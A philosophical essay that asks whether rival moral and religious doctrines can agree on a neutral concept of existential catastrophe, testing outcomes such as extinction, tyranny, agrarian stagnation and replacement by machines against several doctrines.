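This is Greaves's dilemma. The two sides can either agree on which events count as existential catastrophes and dispute how bad they are, or agree on how bad such catastrophes are and dispute which events count. Greaves thinks neither option is clearly better, and among philosophers that seems right, since the disagreement is equally large either way and everyone can see what it is about.

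A political liberal has good reason to prefer agreement on which events count as existential catastrophes. Rawls thought an agreement on justice was worthless if nobody could tell what it required, and "existential catastrophes are terrible" has this fault. It also gives little protection when power shifts, because the winning side can keep the phrase and change what it covers. A transhumanist government could declare that a religious revival threatened humanity's future and still be using the agreed words. If the agreed concept were mass death, the government would have to produce evidence that the revival would kill people on that scale.

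The drawback is that people can agree on the events without agreeing morally. Sidgwick and Narveson can agree that the childless decline is an extinction without agreeing on whether it is bad. Rawls wanted moral agreement as well. A political liberal could get it by choosing events that everyone thinks are very bad, even if some think them far worse than others do. Torres describes a "consensus view" of this kind, that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death. Narveson and Sidgwick can both say this of a nuclear war that kills everyone, though Sidgwick can add that most of the loss comes afterwards.

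Torres illustrates the remaining disagreement with a graph that plots how bad a catastrophe is against the number of people it kills. Almost everyone agrees that the line rises with the number of deaths, and they disagree only about what it does when the last person dies. It levels off for those who object only to the dying, jumps for Sidgwick, and falls for those who think a world without people would be better.

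This suggests that deaths are a better basis for a shared concept than extinction. Political liberals should prefer "an event that kills a large share of humanity, or all of it" to "the end of the species". The concept would then exclude the childless decline, though Sidgwick's followers could still campaign against it. They could fairly complain that the concept leaves out what they care about most, since it treats extinction as only the largest mass killing, but they could still support the concept as a minimum.

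### If tyranny drops out

Greaves gives three examples of disasters that a definition limited to extinction leaves out. In one, a nuclear war or pandemic reduces the survivors to subsistence and advanced civilisation never returns. A count of deaths would include this disaster, because the deaths come first. In another, climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. A count of deaths would leave this out if the population shrank mainly through fewer births. This omission need not trouble a political liberal much, because reasonable doctrines disagree about whether a smaller population is worse.

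Her remaining example is a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. It might keep everyone alive, and the population might even grow. Yet Greaves thinks that even people who don't regard extinction as a great disaster are likely to call such a takeover an existential catastrophe. Fırat Akova, whose essay *Not all extinctions are equal* (2026) deals only with extinction, also accepts that stable totalitarianism may qualify. A concept limited to deaths would therefore leave out an outcome that may be more widely feared than a painless end to the species.

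Limiting the concept in this way could also distort decisions. Suppose governments judged precautions only by how many deaths they would prevent. Worldwide surveillance that stopped every bioterrorist would then have a large benefit and hardly any drawbacks, even if nobody could ever remove the people in charge of it. Governments might create a permanent tyranny and, under the limited definition, correctly report that existential risk had fallen.

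Perhaps tyranny could have a descriptive definition of its own. Greaves explains how to construct one by taking an evaluative definition and substituting descriptive words that pick out the cases that matter in practice. Her example is a sadist who creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, after which life returns to normal. The loss of value might equal that of extinction, but nothing like this is a realistic danger, so the definition could exclude it by requiring the damage to be permanent. In a footnote, Cremer and Kemp similarly suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject.

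Permanence is hard to observe, however. In another of Greaves's cases, a resistance movement hopes to overthrow a world dictatorship, and only the dictator's inner circle knows that AI has made this impossible. Everyone else could study the regime for decades without learning whether the catastrophe had already happened. Replacing permanence with a fixed period, such as a century, would avoid this problem and would be no more arbitrary than a death threshold of 10 per cent. Forecasters could estimate the chance that one regime will control the whole world for a century, killing or imprisoning its opponents, much as they estimate the chance that a tenth of humanity will die within five years.

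They would still have to specify what the regime does to people. They could fairly safely list killing and imprisoning opponents. If they added "prevents anyone from questioning the official faith", they might also include a society that some believers hope for.

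## The case against a neutral concept

Anyone who lists the acts that make a regime a catastrophe has to leave some acts out, and that choice depends on values. Some critics conclude that nobody can build a neutral concept of existential risk. Others say that a neutral concept would be undesirable even if it were possible. A political liberal who accepts the first objection can still try to get close to neutrality, but the second implies that getting closer would make things worse.

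### Open values and hidden ones

Cremer and Kemp make the fullest case that the standard definitions only look neutral. They call the outlook behind these definitions the "techno-utopian approach", a mixture of total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, we ought to do whatever we expect to be best for the far future.

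Bostrom states much of this outlook openly. As Cremer and Kemp explain, his 2013 typology sorts existential risks by how they affect "technological maturity", a stage at which humanity has the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. It has four classes:

1. Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
2. Humanity survives but never gets there, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing or stops advancing.
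3. Humanity gets there in an irredeemably flawed way.
4. Humanity gets there but comes to ruin before it can realise its potential.

The values behind this typology are easy to see. It classifies both a nuclear war that soon kills everyone and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without much new technology as existential catastrophes. A believer who hopes for a devout, low-technology world will find that world in the typology's second class, so she can see at once where she disagrees.

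Ord's definition doesn't mention technology, but Cremer and Kemp, who also call his plan circular, argue that the old values return when he applies the definition. Their main example is his treatment of a permanent return to foraging, in which he never explains why farming, cities, writing or states should bring humanity closer to its potential. They also point out that the last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells admiringly on transhumanism and space settlement.

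In their view, this makes the abstract definition worse than Bostrom's in one respect. Readers can reject or allow for a value they can see, but when a researcher builds it into an abstract word, both the readers and the researcher may miss it.

Cremer and Kemp find further signs of hidden values in policy advice. Ord considers artificial intelligence the largest source of existential risk over the next century, yet by their account his book recommends research into making advanced AI safe and does not recommend delaying or stopping its development. In a footnote they add that people in the field seem more willing to halt dangerous biological research. Bans on that research may look more feasible, but Cremer and Kemp suspect the real reason is that the techno-utopian future depends on AI but not on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. This is weak evidence, since a person with no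 transhumanist hopes could also think a ban on AI unworkable.

Defenders can reply that the origin of a concept does not fix its content. In 1689 John Locke defended religious toleration partly on the ground that forced worship cannot please God, and he denied it to atheists. Atheists now defend toleration without accepting his theology. Similarly, transhumanists may have shaped the first definitions of existential risk, but Thomists and contractualists can use the idea too. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that many theories of value give us reason to worry about extinction.

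The reply is correct, but Locke's theology did affect what he meant by toleration, and later liberals had to notice the exclusion of atheists before they could remove it. So we have to look at the content. We can test Ord's example by removing the deaths. Any collapse that soon returned everyone to foraging would kill billions of people, and nearly everybody would call that a catastrophe. Suppose instead that people choose to return to foraging gradually over several thousand years, having fewer children in each generation. If this is still ruin, the definition contains a judgement about what humanity ought to become. If it is not, the deaths explained our verdict, and a definition could mention them directly.

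The charge of hidden values therefore holds for the terms "potential" and "desirable". It is much weaker against a concept that covers mass death and a few specified kinds of oppression. Such a concept also relies on values, but those values are explicit, and most reasonable doctrines accept them.

### Acting on sound views of the good

Perfectionists ask why anyone should want a neutral concept. In politics, perfectionism is the view that some ways of life are objectively better than others and that the state may promote the better ones. In *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, Wall explains how Raz combined this view with liberalism. Raz valued autonomy, but only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile.

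The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) quotes Raz's warning that strict neutrality would endanger "many cherished aspects of our culture", because valuable ways of life need political support. It also reports Wall's complaint that neutralists care too much about the benefits of agreement and too little about everything else.

Perfectionism is most persuasive when the stakes are very high. Suppose a cheap and harmless drug keeps everyone content. Nobody has to take it, and people live long lives and treat one another fairly. But their friendships are shallow, they learn little and make nothing, and after a few centuries nobody wants anything else. A count of deaths would miss this outcome, and Porter and Gibbons's definition probably would too, but a perfectionist could call it ruin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes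 Parfit's suggestion that a change may be for the worse, even if it greatly benefits people, when it involves the loss of one of "the best things in life". If a government could prevent the permanent loss of nearly all these things by taxing the drug, it seems perverse to forbid the tax because some citizens reasonably disagree about what makes life good.

Neutralists usually answer that the tax would fail to respect those citizens. The encyclopedia replies that people can change their minds when they meet new arguments. A government that explains honestly why it favours one way of life appeals to its citizens' reason, which arguably respects them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that people's doctrines are central to their search for meaning, so a government that disparages a doctrine ranks its followers below other citizens. Her objection is strong for a monk's faith but weaker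 for somebody's fondness for a drug.

The greater difficulty is that perfectionists disagree about the good. Some identify it with developing human nature, while others list separate goods such as friendship and knowledge. A transhumanist might add abilities that nobody has yet. If governments may act on sound views of the good, then in practice each will act on the view it believes to be sound, as Bostrom's fundamentalist rulers would. A perfectionist and those rulers would each say that the other is mistaken.

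The encyclopedia also describes a more cautious version, under which the state should stay neutral between ideals that cannot be ranked by reason, while still favouring them over worthless ways of life. The devout, low-technology world and a high-technology Earth with many cultures might both be worthwhile, and then neither would count as ruin, but the drugged world still could.

Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, moves even closer to Rawls. Tahzib agrees that people should be able to justify the terms of their political life to all reasonable citizens, because this creates a valuable kind of civic friendship, but argues that the state may promote the good life within that limit. On this view, a shared concept of ruin could include the loss of certain human goods if every reasonable citizen had grounds to recognise them. Matthews (2023),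 in *The shallow ecology of public reason liberalism*, warns that this position needs very strict limits on which ideals qualify, because otherwise anyone can claim that reasonable people must share their own.

### Questions too grave to set aside

Setting a moral question aside sometimes assumes an answer to it. Sandel (1994), in a review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, gives the example of abortion. Many liberals say that the state should take no position on whether a fetus has the moral status of a child and leave the decision to each woman. But if the Catholic Church is right about the fetus, the political liberal has to explain why toleration and women's equality should take priority over preventing some 1.5 million deaths a year (Sandel's figure). So people who find it reasonable to set the question aside must already be fairly confident that the Church is wrong. Sandel supports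 the right to abortion, but thinks its defenders should argue openly that an early fetus is not a child.

Sandel's historical example is the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted the federal government to take no position on slavery and let the people of each territory decide, partly to avoid a civil war. Lincoln replied that only someone who saw nothing wrong in slavery could be indifferent to whether it spread. A political liberal today can oppose slavery by appealing to the ideal of equal citizenship in American public culture. Sandel points out that this ideal owes much to the Civil War and later civil rights struggles. In 1858 the Constitution accommodated slavery, and many abolitionists made religious arguments that public reason would not have allowed.

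The corresponding question for existential risk is whether we lose anything if future people never exist. A concept that covers only deaths sets this question aside. If Sidgwick was right that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime, such a concept leaves out most of what is bad about extinction. Like Douglas, a government that relied on it would then be keeping the peace by ignoring the greatest wrong of its time. We will find it easier to set the question aside the more confident we are that nobody loses anything by not being born.

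A liberal can rightly answer that a definition permits nothing, unlike Douglas's policy, which allowed slaveholders to take slaves into new territory. But Sidgwick's followers would have a real grievance if governments used the definition to decide which dangers to spend money on.

Sandel also argues that people disagree as reasonably about justice as they do about religion. Some of these disputes are only about how to apply a shared principle, such as whether free speech covers advertising. But a libertarian who thinks that taxing the rich to help the poor violates the rights of the rich disagrees with an egalitarian about the principle itself. A definition of ruin that draws its values from justice, as Porter and Gibbons's does, will therefore meet reasonable opposition even if it takes nothing from religion.

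### Agreement that leaves people out

The Belgian political theorist Mouffe, in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), doubts that any consensus can include everybody. She thinks nobody can keep religious and philosophical disputes out of an agreement on justice, because people's values also conflict over the basic principles of politics. She accepts that a democracy must limit which positions count as legitimate, but she objects when people present these limits as requirements of reason or morality rather than as political decisions.

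Anyone who declares a consensus on what would ruin humanity's future could easily make antinatalists, believers who look forward to the end of history, and people who would welcome our replacement by machines seem confused or dangerous. In fact they have lost a political argument, and perhaps one that never took place. Mouffe blames the growth of religious and ethnic fundamentalism on democracies that offer people too little to identify with. She asserts this very large causal claim more than she supports it, but it is plausible that people resent hearing that they don't count as reasonable.

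Mouffe also borrows a point from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people can communicate only if they agree in their judgements as well as in their definitions. Two governments might both define ruin as permanent tyranny and still disagree about whether each actual regime qualifies. Mouffe thinks agreement in judgements comes from a shared way of life and not from argument. If so, a worldwide concept will work best when applying it depends on judgements people everywhere already share, such as whether somebody is dead.

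None of this shows that people should stop looking for agreement. Fossen (2008) examines Mouffe and other theorists who put conflict at the centre of politics, and argues that pluralism does not by itself support their view, which also needs moral commitments such as opposition to violence and exclusion. Someone who opposes exclusion has good reason to want a concept that excludes as few people as possible, even if it can't include everyone. Mouffe's argument is more useful as advice about presentation: supporters of a shared concept should say whom it leaves out and let those people reopen the question.

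### The precedent of environmental ethics

Philosophers have disputed whether public reason can protect nature for its own sake. Matthews argues that it cannot. Citizens may defend a forest on the grounds that it gives people clean air, medicine and pleasure, but not on the grounds that it matters in itself, because a reasonable Kantian may believe that only beings with reason have moral standing.

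Human-centred reasons justify a good deal of protection of nature at present. But Matthews imagines that technology allows people to live comfortably and justly with only a fifth of today's wildlife. Public reason would then offer no principled objection to losing the rest. He quotes the philosopher Simon Hailwood, who says that if we value nature only for its usefulness, we can have little more than a modus vivendi with it. Such a truce would last only until we became powerful enough to do without nature.

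The philosophers Derek Bell and Mark Michael reply that Rawls limited public reason to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, and did not count the protection of nature among them. On this view, citizens could vote for a nature reserve because they think nature sacred, just as they may vote for a public art gallery because they think art ennobles people. Matthews grants that a ban on hosepipes during a drought hardly affects anyone's basic liberties. But he thinks carbon taxes, laws to reduce meat-eating and large restrictions on farming to save the Amazon affect basic liberties or economic justice so much that exempting them from public reason would be arbitrary. Some of Rawls's followers reject the exemption altogether. Charles Larmore applies public reason to every coercive law, and Jonathan Quong to everything the state does.

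Hailwood tries to bring nature into public reason by arguing that reasonable citizens must respect its "otherness", meaning that it has purposes of its own. Matthews replies that a person could accept everything Rawls wrote and still regard nature as a resource. If Hailwood may add his own view to the definition of a reasonable citizen, so may everybody else. The same reply works against anyone who says that all reasonable people must want humanity to have a long future.

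Bell and Michael's answer would help with some existential risks. A telescope that tracks asteroids costs a little tax money and restricts nobody, so on their reading citizens could vote for it on any grounds, including the trillions of happy lives it might make possible. But inspecting every biology laboratory in the world would affect basic liberties, so its supporters would need reasons that others could accept.

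The precedent also shows that a concept of human ruin omits the loss of wildlife. A comfortable world with only a fifth of its wildlife left would not be an existential catastrophe by any human-centred definition, although an environmentalist might say that we had ruined the Earth. Matthews suspects that most people would feel some unease about such a world, but he does not consider his objection decisive. A political liberal can fairly say that existential risk was always about humanity, but then nobody should treat the concept as a complete list of the worst things that could happen.

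### The precedent of bioethics

Fleck is more hopeful in *Public Reason, Bioethics, and Public Policy*. He expects public reason to reduce, but not end, moral disagreement about medicine by removing arguments that depend on a single doctrine or on bad science. Citizens can then choose democratically among the reasonable options that remain.

Brain death is Fleck's most convincing case. Surgeons need organs from donors who are dead, but a patient on a ventilator still looks alive after the brain has stopped working. He thinks citizens can accept a neurological test for death without settling what death ultimately is, because almost anyone might one day need a transplant. People whose religion rejects the test can refuse to donate or receive organs.

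The solution works fairly well because objectors can opt out of organ donation. But Fleck says that doctors would still declare them dead by the neurological test, and their intensive care may then end. This suggests that a definition can harm people who reject it, even when it demands nothing of them. New Jersey goes further and lets people reject the test itself on religious grounds. Existential risk leaves much less room for exemptions, because a believer who can keep her own organs still shares the future of the species with everyone else.

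Fleck infers from how people act that hardly anyone really regards embryos as children. If a laboratory were on fire, nearly everyone would save a five-year-old girl before a tank of a thousand frozen embryos. Some 40 to 60 per cent of conceptions fail to produce a baby, yet few opponents of abortion treat this as an emergency. His critics answer that letting an embryo die is different from killing it, but both sides can at least discuss these examples without first agreeing on a theology.

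Then Fleck claims that he was never an embryo. The embryo had his DNA, he says, but "I" came into existence gradually, through consciousness, language and relationships. He presents this as a scientific fact that depends on no comprehensive doctrine. Biologists can establish when a nervous system forms, but not whether a person is a living body or a conscious mind that develops in one. Philosophers dispute that question, and Fleck's own notes cite some who think an embryo is already the same kind of being as an adult. As Sandel would predict, Fleck has taken a side on the question he meant to avoid, and readers may not notice because he calls his view science.

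His article also contains a better way to detect hidden values. Fleck asks devout Christians who want laws against contraception to imagine Muslims and Hindus uniting to ban pork and beef. One could apply the same test to definitions of ruin. A transhumanist who would count a freely chosen devout world as an existential catastrophe should imagine believers writing a definition that counts a freely chosen posthuman world as one. If their definition seems sectarian to him, he should accept that his own is sectarian too.

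### Neutral reasons for using force

The political liberal's best reply is that the state need only be neutral in how it justifies its actions. It may not appeal to views of the good about which people reasonably disagree, but its laws and concepts may still express values. As Tahzib notes, critics often call neutrality an illusion because every policy helps some ways of life more than others, and neutralists answer that they only ever meant this neutrality of justification. A law against murder expresses a strong moral judgement and easily satisfies the principle, and a concept of existential risk that covered mass death and enslavement could satisfy it too. Transhumanists could still use Bostrom's typology among themselves, but a government could not cite it as a reason to close a monastery.

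The American philosopher Thomas Nagel defends a similar distinction. His essay *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* notes that the American Civil Liberties Union defends Nazis' right to demonstrate, although most of its supporters presumably think the demonstrations wrong. Some people also believe that abortion is wrong but that their reasons cannot justify using state power against those who disagree. Nagel criticised Sandel along these lines in The New York Review of Books in 2006. Sandel answered in a letter to the magazine that liberals who claim to be neutral about the fetus insult their opponents. Nagel replied that liberals need not claim neutrality, because they can say what they think of the fetus and argue separately, on the basis of equal respect, against using state power to impose a religious or highly personal value.

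This reply answers much of the charge of hidden values, but existential risk makes neutral justifications suspiciously easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Alan Patten and Matthew Kramer that a state promoting one religion to keep the peace has a neutral justification but is plainly not neutral. A government that disliked a religious revival could likewise claim that the resulting unrest raised the chance of a war that would kill everyone by a thousandth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that is 80,000 expected deaths, which might seem to justify almost anything. Neutralists can add that the state must not pursue neutral ends by trying to favour some permissible ways of life over others. This rule would forbid using the risk of war as a pretext, but someone would have to show that the government was doing so.

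The principle also barely applies to influence that involves no force. According to *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, the philosopher Gerald Gaus bases his argument for neutrality on the idea that coercion needs a moral justification. But a definition of existential risk can affect where money and attention go long before anyone passes a law. Cremer and Kemp note that wealthy donors fund much of the field, that a report by the UN Secretary-General refers to existential risks, and that a think tank passes the field's advice to the British government. Quong's broader principle would cover public spending, but not private donations. The charge of hidden values still applies to those donations, so Cremer and Kemp's remedy of stating values openly is still necessary.

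Perfectionism is less of a threat to a neutral concept. A perfectionist can agree that mass death and enslavement are ruin, and then argue that governments should also guard against the loss of friendship or knowledge. The perfectionist and the political liberal then disagree about what else the state may do, but they still share a concept of ruin. Mouffe's demand for honesty about who is excluded also stands, but a political liberal can meet it. The environmentalist's complaint is harder to meet, because neutrality of justification requires public arguments for protecting nature to be human-centred.

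Sandel's objection is the most serious of those that remain, and Nagel partly concedes it. He writes that equal respect is only one value, and that it may fail to persuade someone convinced that abortion is as bad as killing a child. A follower of Sidgwick could be just as hard to persuade, and so could a believer who thinks a posthuman world would cut every later generation off from salvation. To show they are wrong, a political liberal would have to argue about population ethics or theology. Nagel takes some comfort from Catholics who think abortion is wrong but still defend the legal right to it. A shared concept of existential risk would need the support of many people like them, who accept the concept even though they believe it leaves out something terrible.

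## Which outcomes rival doctrines would all call ruin

A concept of ruin that omits some terrible outcomes is easier to accept if it omits only a few. How many it must omit depends on how far rival doctrines agree about disasters other than massacres. Mogensen observes that many people think human extinction would be a catastrophe but agree less about why. Their reasons matter when the case changes, because someone who objects only to the killing has no objection if the last humans all die of old age.

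Six invented outcomes bring out the differences:

1. An engineered virus kills everyone within a month.
2. Everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last people die peacefully in old age.
3. One party takes over the world and kills or imprisons its opponents, and nobody can ever remove it.
4. Half a billion people at a time live contentedly in farming villages for a million years, without advanced technology.
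5. Over several centuries, posthumans or intelligent machines peacefully take humanity's place.
6. Humanity survives and settles other planets, but billions of beings live in agony.

In the table, "yes" means that followers of the doctrine would count the outcome as ruin, a disaster that humanity should go to great lengths to avoid. A dagger marks a verdict inferred from what the doctrine implies about other matters. Every other verdict rests on a text about the same case or a very similar one. Utilitarians assess outcomes, but contractualists assess what people do to one another, so a contractualist "yes" means that bringing about the outcome would be gravely wrong.

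| Outcome | Total utilitarianism | Moral-powers definition | Thomist Christianity | Contractualism | Transhumanism | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | Yes: future happiness lost | Yes: nobody left to have the powers | Yes: we fail in our God-given end | Yes: deaths and terror | Yes: no posthuman future | The killing, yes; the absence of people, no† |
| Voluntary childlessness | Yes: future happiness lost | Yes: nobody left to have the powers† | Yes: humanity neglects its duty to procreate | No: nobody has a complaint | Yes: no posthuman future† | No: less bad than continuing |
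| Permanent tyranny | Yes, if most lives go badly | Yes: it destroys the powers | Probably: it obstructs the search for truth† | Yes: its subjects can object† | Yes, if it blocks posthuman life | Yes, if it is cruel† |
| Agrarian society | Probably: far fewer lives† | No: the powers survive† | No: people can still reach their end† | No, if it keeps basic medicine† | Yes: human nature never changes | No: comparatively little suffering† |
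| Peaceful replacement | No, if the successors live well | Unclear: machines might have the powers† | Yes, though Riedener leaves it open | No, if nobody uses force† | No: this is the hope | Only if the successors suffer† |
| Vast suffering | Only if misery outweighs happiness† | Only if it destroys the powers† | Probably not: a great evil, but people can still reach their end† | Yes, if the victims are people† | Probably: a badly flawed future† | Yes: the worst outcome |

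Nineteen of the 36 verdicts carry a dagger, and thirteen of those are in the three rows where humanity survives. So the verdicts are much firmer on extinction than on bad futures, and a transhumanist or a Thomist might well want to correct some of them.

### Killing everyone and ruling everyone

Five columns have a plain yes for sudden extinction, with clear support in the texts. Porter and Gibbons, for instance, list nuclear war and engineered pandemics among their standard examples, and Finneron-Burns gives the contractualist's objection to the suffering and trauma extinction would cause.

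It is harder to say what suffering-focused views would call ruin. Knutsson (2022) starts from the view that extinction would be less bad than humanity's continued existence. Possible reasons include the horrors that some people endure, the harm humans do to other beings, and the chance that survival will lead to something worse. He does not claim that extinction would be good or that anyone should long for it, and he excludes killing everyone from his discussion. He defends ordinary acts, such as arguing that governments should spend less on colonising space and more on preventing extreme violence.

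People moved by concern for victims would presumably condemn the virus. But they would object to the killing rather than the empty world that follows, and this affects what they would risk. Knutsson imagines a country under attack. Someone extremely anxious to avoid extinction might tolerate war crimes there for fear that helping would start a larger war. Someone who counts only the harm to existing beings might be more willing to help, though both would call the death of everyone a disaster.

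Tyranny does slightly better, since the answer in every column is yes or leans towards yes. But the agreement depends on the kind of tyranny. In Greaves's example, most future people have very low welfare, and the total utilitarian objects because total welfare has fallen so far. If the ruling party keeps its subjects healthy and cheerful and only forbids them to question it, the utilitarian loses most of that objection and the suffering-focused critic loses nearly all of theirs. The contractualist can still object on behalf of each subject who has no say. A party that used its power to give everyone a longer life and a sharper mind might even appeal to some transhumanists.

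The Thomist verdict is uncertain for a different reason. A party that banned worship and free inquiry would obstruct people's natural inclination to know the truth about God. But Christians have kept their faith under persecution since Roman times, so a Thomist could call the regime a monstrous injustice and still believe its subjects can reach the end for which God made them.

Rival doctrines do not all count vast suffering as ruin. Suppose that for every being in agony a thousand others flourish. A total utilitarian may think this future very good on balance, while a suffering-focused critic thinks it the worst of the six. The contractualist sides with the critic if the victims are people, because small benefits to others do not outweigh one person's complaint about being tortured. The moral-powers definition may not count this case as ruin, since humanity as a whole could keep its powers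 while the victims lost theirs. The doctrines therefore agree mainly when suffering is so widespread that hardly anyone can live a life of their own, and it then looks much like the tyranny.

### If nobody has children

Adherents of one doctrine firmly call violent extinction ruin but would not say the same of a nonviolent one, and people with a suffering-focused view would find nothing in it to condemn. Total utilitarians would judge the two cases almost the same way, since nearly all the lost happiness in either case would have been that of future people.

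The Thomist would also still call this ruin, but with less support. The duty to have children falls on humanity collectively, and here nobody fulfils it. Riedener's argument from pride is weaker in this case because no dangerous technology is involved. But he adds that actively preventing people from coming into existence can amount to claiming a power that belongs to God. Christians already disagree about whether a couple who simply never have children are doing that.

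Taken literally, the moral-powers definition counts it as ruin if humanity ends because people choose not to have children, just as it did for Parfit's long-lived last generation. This is odd because people would have ended the moral powers by using them, since deciding whether children belong in a good life clearly exercises the capacity for a conception of the good.

The contractualist's no depends on the ending being peaceful. The last people born would grow old with no young farmers or nurses, a position they never agreed to be in. They could reasonably reject a principle that let everyone else stop having children without providing for them. A peaceful ending would therefore need many decades of careful preparation, and the contractualist could object to most realistic versions.

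Knutsson remarks that childlessness on this scale might be considered unrealistic. If so, a shared concept can omit it with little practical loss, even though the doctrines in four of the six columns count it as ruin. The omission still matters to adherents of those four, because it shows that the concept does not protect what they most value about survival.

### A million years of farming

The doctrines divide differently over the villages, and the total utilitarian's verdict depends partly on how many people will live. If half a billion people are alive at any time and each lives for sixty years, about eight trillion people will live in the villages over a million years. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate, by the researcher Jason Matheney, of 10^16 future people if humanity never leaves the Earth, which is about 1,200 times as many. A utilitarian who was certain of the larger number would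 think that choosing the villages meant losing more than 99.9 per cent of future people.

Suppose the alternative to the villages is a gamble between Matheny's 10^16 people and early extinction, and that all the lives are equally happy. If we set α at 0.9 in Greaves's formula, the villages are an existential catastrophe only when the chance of the large future is above about 1 in 120. Between 1 in 120 and 1 in 1,200, they are a loss but not a catastrophe. Below 1 in 1,200, they are the better choice. Most utilitarians who write about the far future put the chance above 1 in 120, and some expect far larger populations, which is why the table says "probably". But two people with the same values could disagree about whether the villages are ruin because one of them thinks nuclear war is more likely.

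Transhumanists can reach their verdict without such sums. In a passage that Cremer and Kemp quote, Bostrom writes that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". This applies even if the villagers are happy, because he thinks they would lose something they have never had.

The doctrines in the remaining columns would not call this outcome ruin, though their answer is conditional. Before modern medicine, about half of all children died before adulthood. A mother in one of the villages could reasonably reject a principle that had allowed earlier generations to discard vaccines and antibiotics. A contractualist can accept a society without space travel much more easily than one without medicine, and the word "contented" could describe either.

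Thomists don't have to like the villages either. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a document by theologians who advise the Vatican, criticises the dream of using technology to escape the human condition. It also warns against resigning ourselves to every limitation and welcomes what medicine has done for public health. A Catholic might therefore think the villagers had neglected some of their gifts, but this does not suggest that they could not live well and reach God.

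The Thomist has a more pressing worry about safety. Riedener argues that if we ought to preserve the species, we must guard against asteroids as well as against ourselves. Villagers without telescopes or rockets cannot do this. They might be lucky, since Porter and Gibbons note that an asteroid may not threaten humanity with extinction for several million years. Still, anyone who counts sudden extinction as ruin has a reason to keep enough technology to prevent it. Agreement on stagnation seems to go no further, because people can agree that giving up all protection would be reckless without agreeing that humanity has to keep advancing.

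### Successors

The total utilitarian and the transhumanist, who object most to the villages, object least to replacement. Greaves thinks that replacement by intelligent and sentient successors need not be a catastrophe. She adds in a footnote that even machines that feel nothing could take over without an existential catastrophe, provided they went on to create large numbers of other beings with high welfare. Cremer and Kemp describe the transhumanist position as preserving humans so that they can give rise to a more valuable species.

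The International Theological Commission takes the opposite view. It distinguishes transhumanists, who want to perfect human beings and perhaps abolish death, from posthumanists in the strict sense, who deny that there is a human form worth preserving. It holds that the tension between our finitude and our longing for the infinite cannot be resolved by "any form of substitution or suppression of the human". Its document is about salvation rather than risk, but it clearly opposes replacing human beings.

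It also draws on a principle it describes as inherited from humanism, that our actions should be compatible with "the permanence of an authentically human life on earth". A nonreligious reader could accept this principle and also reject replacement. But "authentically human" has the same fault as "desirable" in Bostrom's definition, because each reader has to decide what it means. A transhumanist could say that wanting to become something better is itself authentically human.

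Thomists might not all agree with the International Theological Commission. Riedener leaves open whether turning ourselves into a higher intelligence would be a form of pride or a natural use of our capacities, and whether the universe would lose its most valuable part or gain a more perfect form of reason. The Commission could reply that an immortal soul gives each human being its form, and with it a transcendence that technology cannot achieve, but this would settle the matter only for people who believe in souls.

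Porter and Gibbons write about humanity's ability to develop the moral powers, and they treat the elimination of our species as the end of that ability. But Rawls's political conception of the person does not require membership in a particular species. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that it does not require the ability to feel anything either. On their reading, a machine with no inner experience could in principle have both moral powers and so count as a person. They think that present AI systems fall short, and that systems with these powers will probably exist only if somebody deliberately builds them.

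Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue against the obvious response, which is to require that persons be sentient. If any sentience at all were enough, a machine that already had both moral powers would go from the status of an object to that of a citizen by becoming about as sentient as a shrimp. A higher threshold would exclude a being that fell just below it, however well that being reasoned about justice. Varying status by degree of sentience would produce something like a caste system. The requirement would also rest on a contested doctrine about what sentience is.

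Rival doctrines would disagree about whether either of two imaginary successor civilisations counts as ruin. In the first, unfeeling machines argue about justice, honour their agreements and revise their plans for life. If what matters is the moral powers, regardless of who has them, nothing has gone wrong. A total utilitarian would see no value in these machines unless they created happy beings, while a suffering-focused critic might think this the safest future available. In the second civilisation, simple minds live in uninterrupted bliss but cannot deliberate. The utilitarian could regard this as the best of all futures, but it is ruin under the moral-powers definition. Adopting any rule that accepts one civilisation and rejects the other means taking a side in a dispute that reasonable people are far from settling.

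The arguments in *Artificial Persons* do not quite require a political liberal to be content with the unfeeling machines. They concern how a society should treat a being that already exists, cooperates and asks for its rights. Demanding proof of its inner life before letting it vote would be insulting and probably unfair. Deciding whether to hand the world over to such beings is different, because the successors would not yet exist and so nobody's claims would be denied. It seems quite reasonable for the people deciding to ask whether anybody would be there to enjoy the world.

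Howells-Whitaker and Lazar themselves doubt that artificial and human persons could live under the same principles without major changes. Artificial persons might copy themselves, merge, restore earlier versions and survive indefinitely, whereas Rawls wrote for mortal beings of roughly equal capacities who need one another. These differences give a political liberal a reason to be careful about creating artificial persons, but not a reason to call a world of them ruined. A preference for our own species, a belief in souls or a theory of consciousness would supply such a reason, but none of these can be common ground among rival doctrines. Their adherents can share an objection to replacement by force, because almost every doctrine recognises the complaint of people who lose their lives or their say in the future, whatever the newcomers are like.

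### Agreeing only on the worst

Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value reject. This seems to conflict with their claim, in the same paper, that we must define what is morally valuable before we can identify what is dystopian. But the suggestion is still a good one, because people can agree that an outcome is bad without agreeing on what would be best, just as friends with different favourite restaurants can agree to avoid one that made them ill.

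"Most theories" is the wrong standard for a political liberal, however. Voluntary childlessness counts as ruin in four of the six columns, so a majority vote would put it on the list despite the objections of the contractualist and the suffering-focused critic. The result would also depend on which doctrines had columns. Replacing total utilitarianism and transhumanism with two schools of Buddhism could change it, and there is no neutral way to decide how many columns Christianity should get. Rawls's standard avoids this because every reasonable doctrine must be able to endorse an entry.

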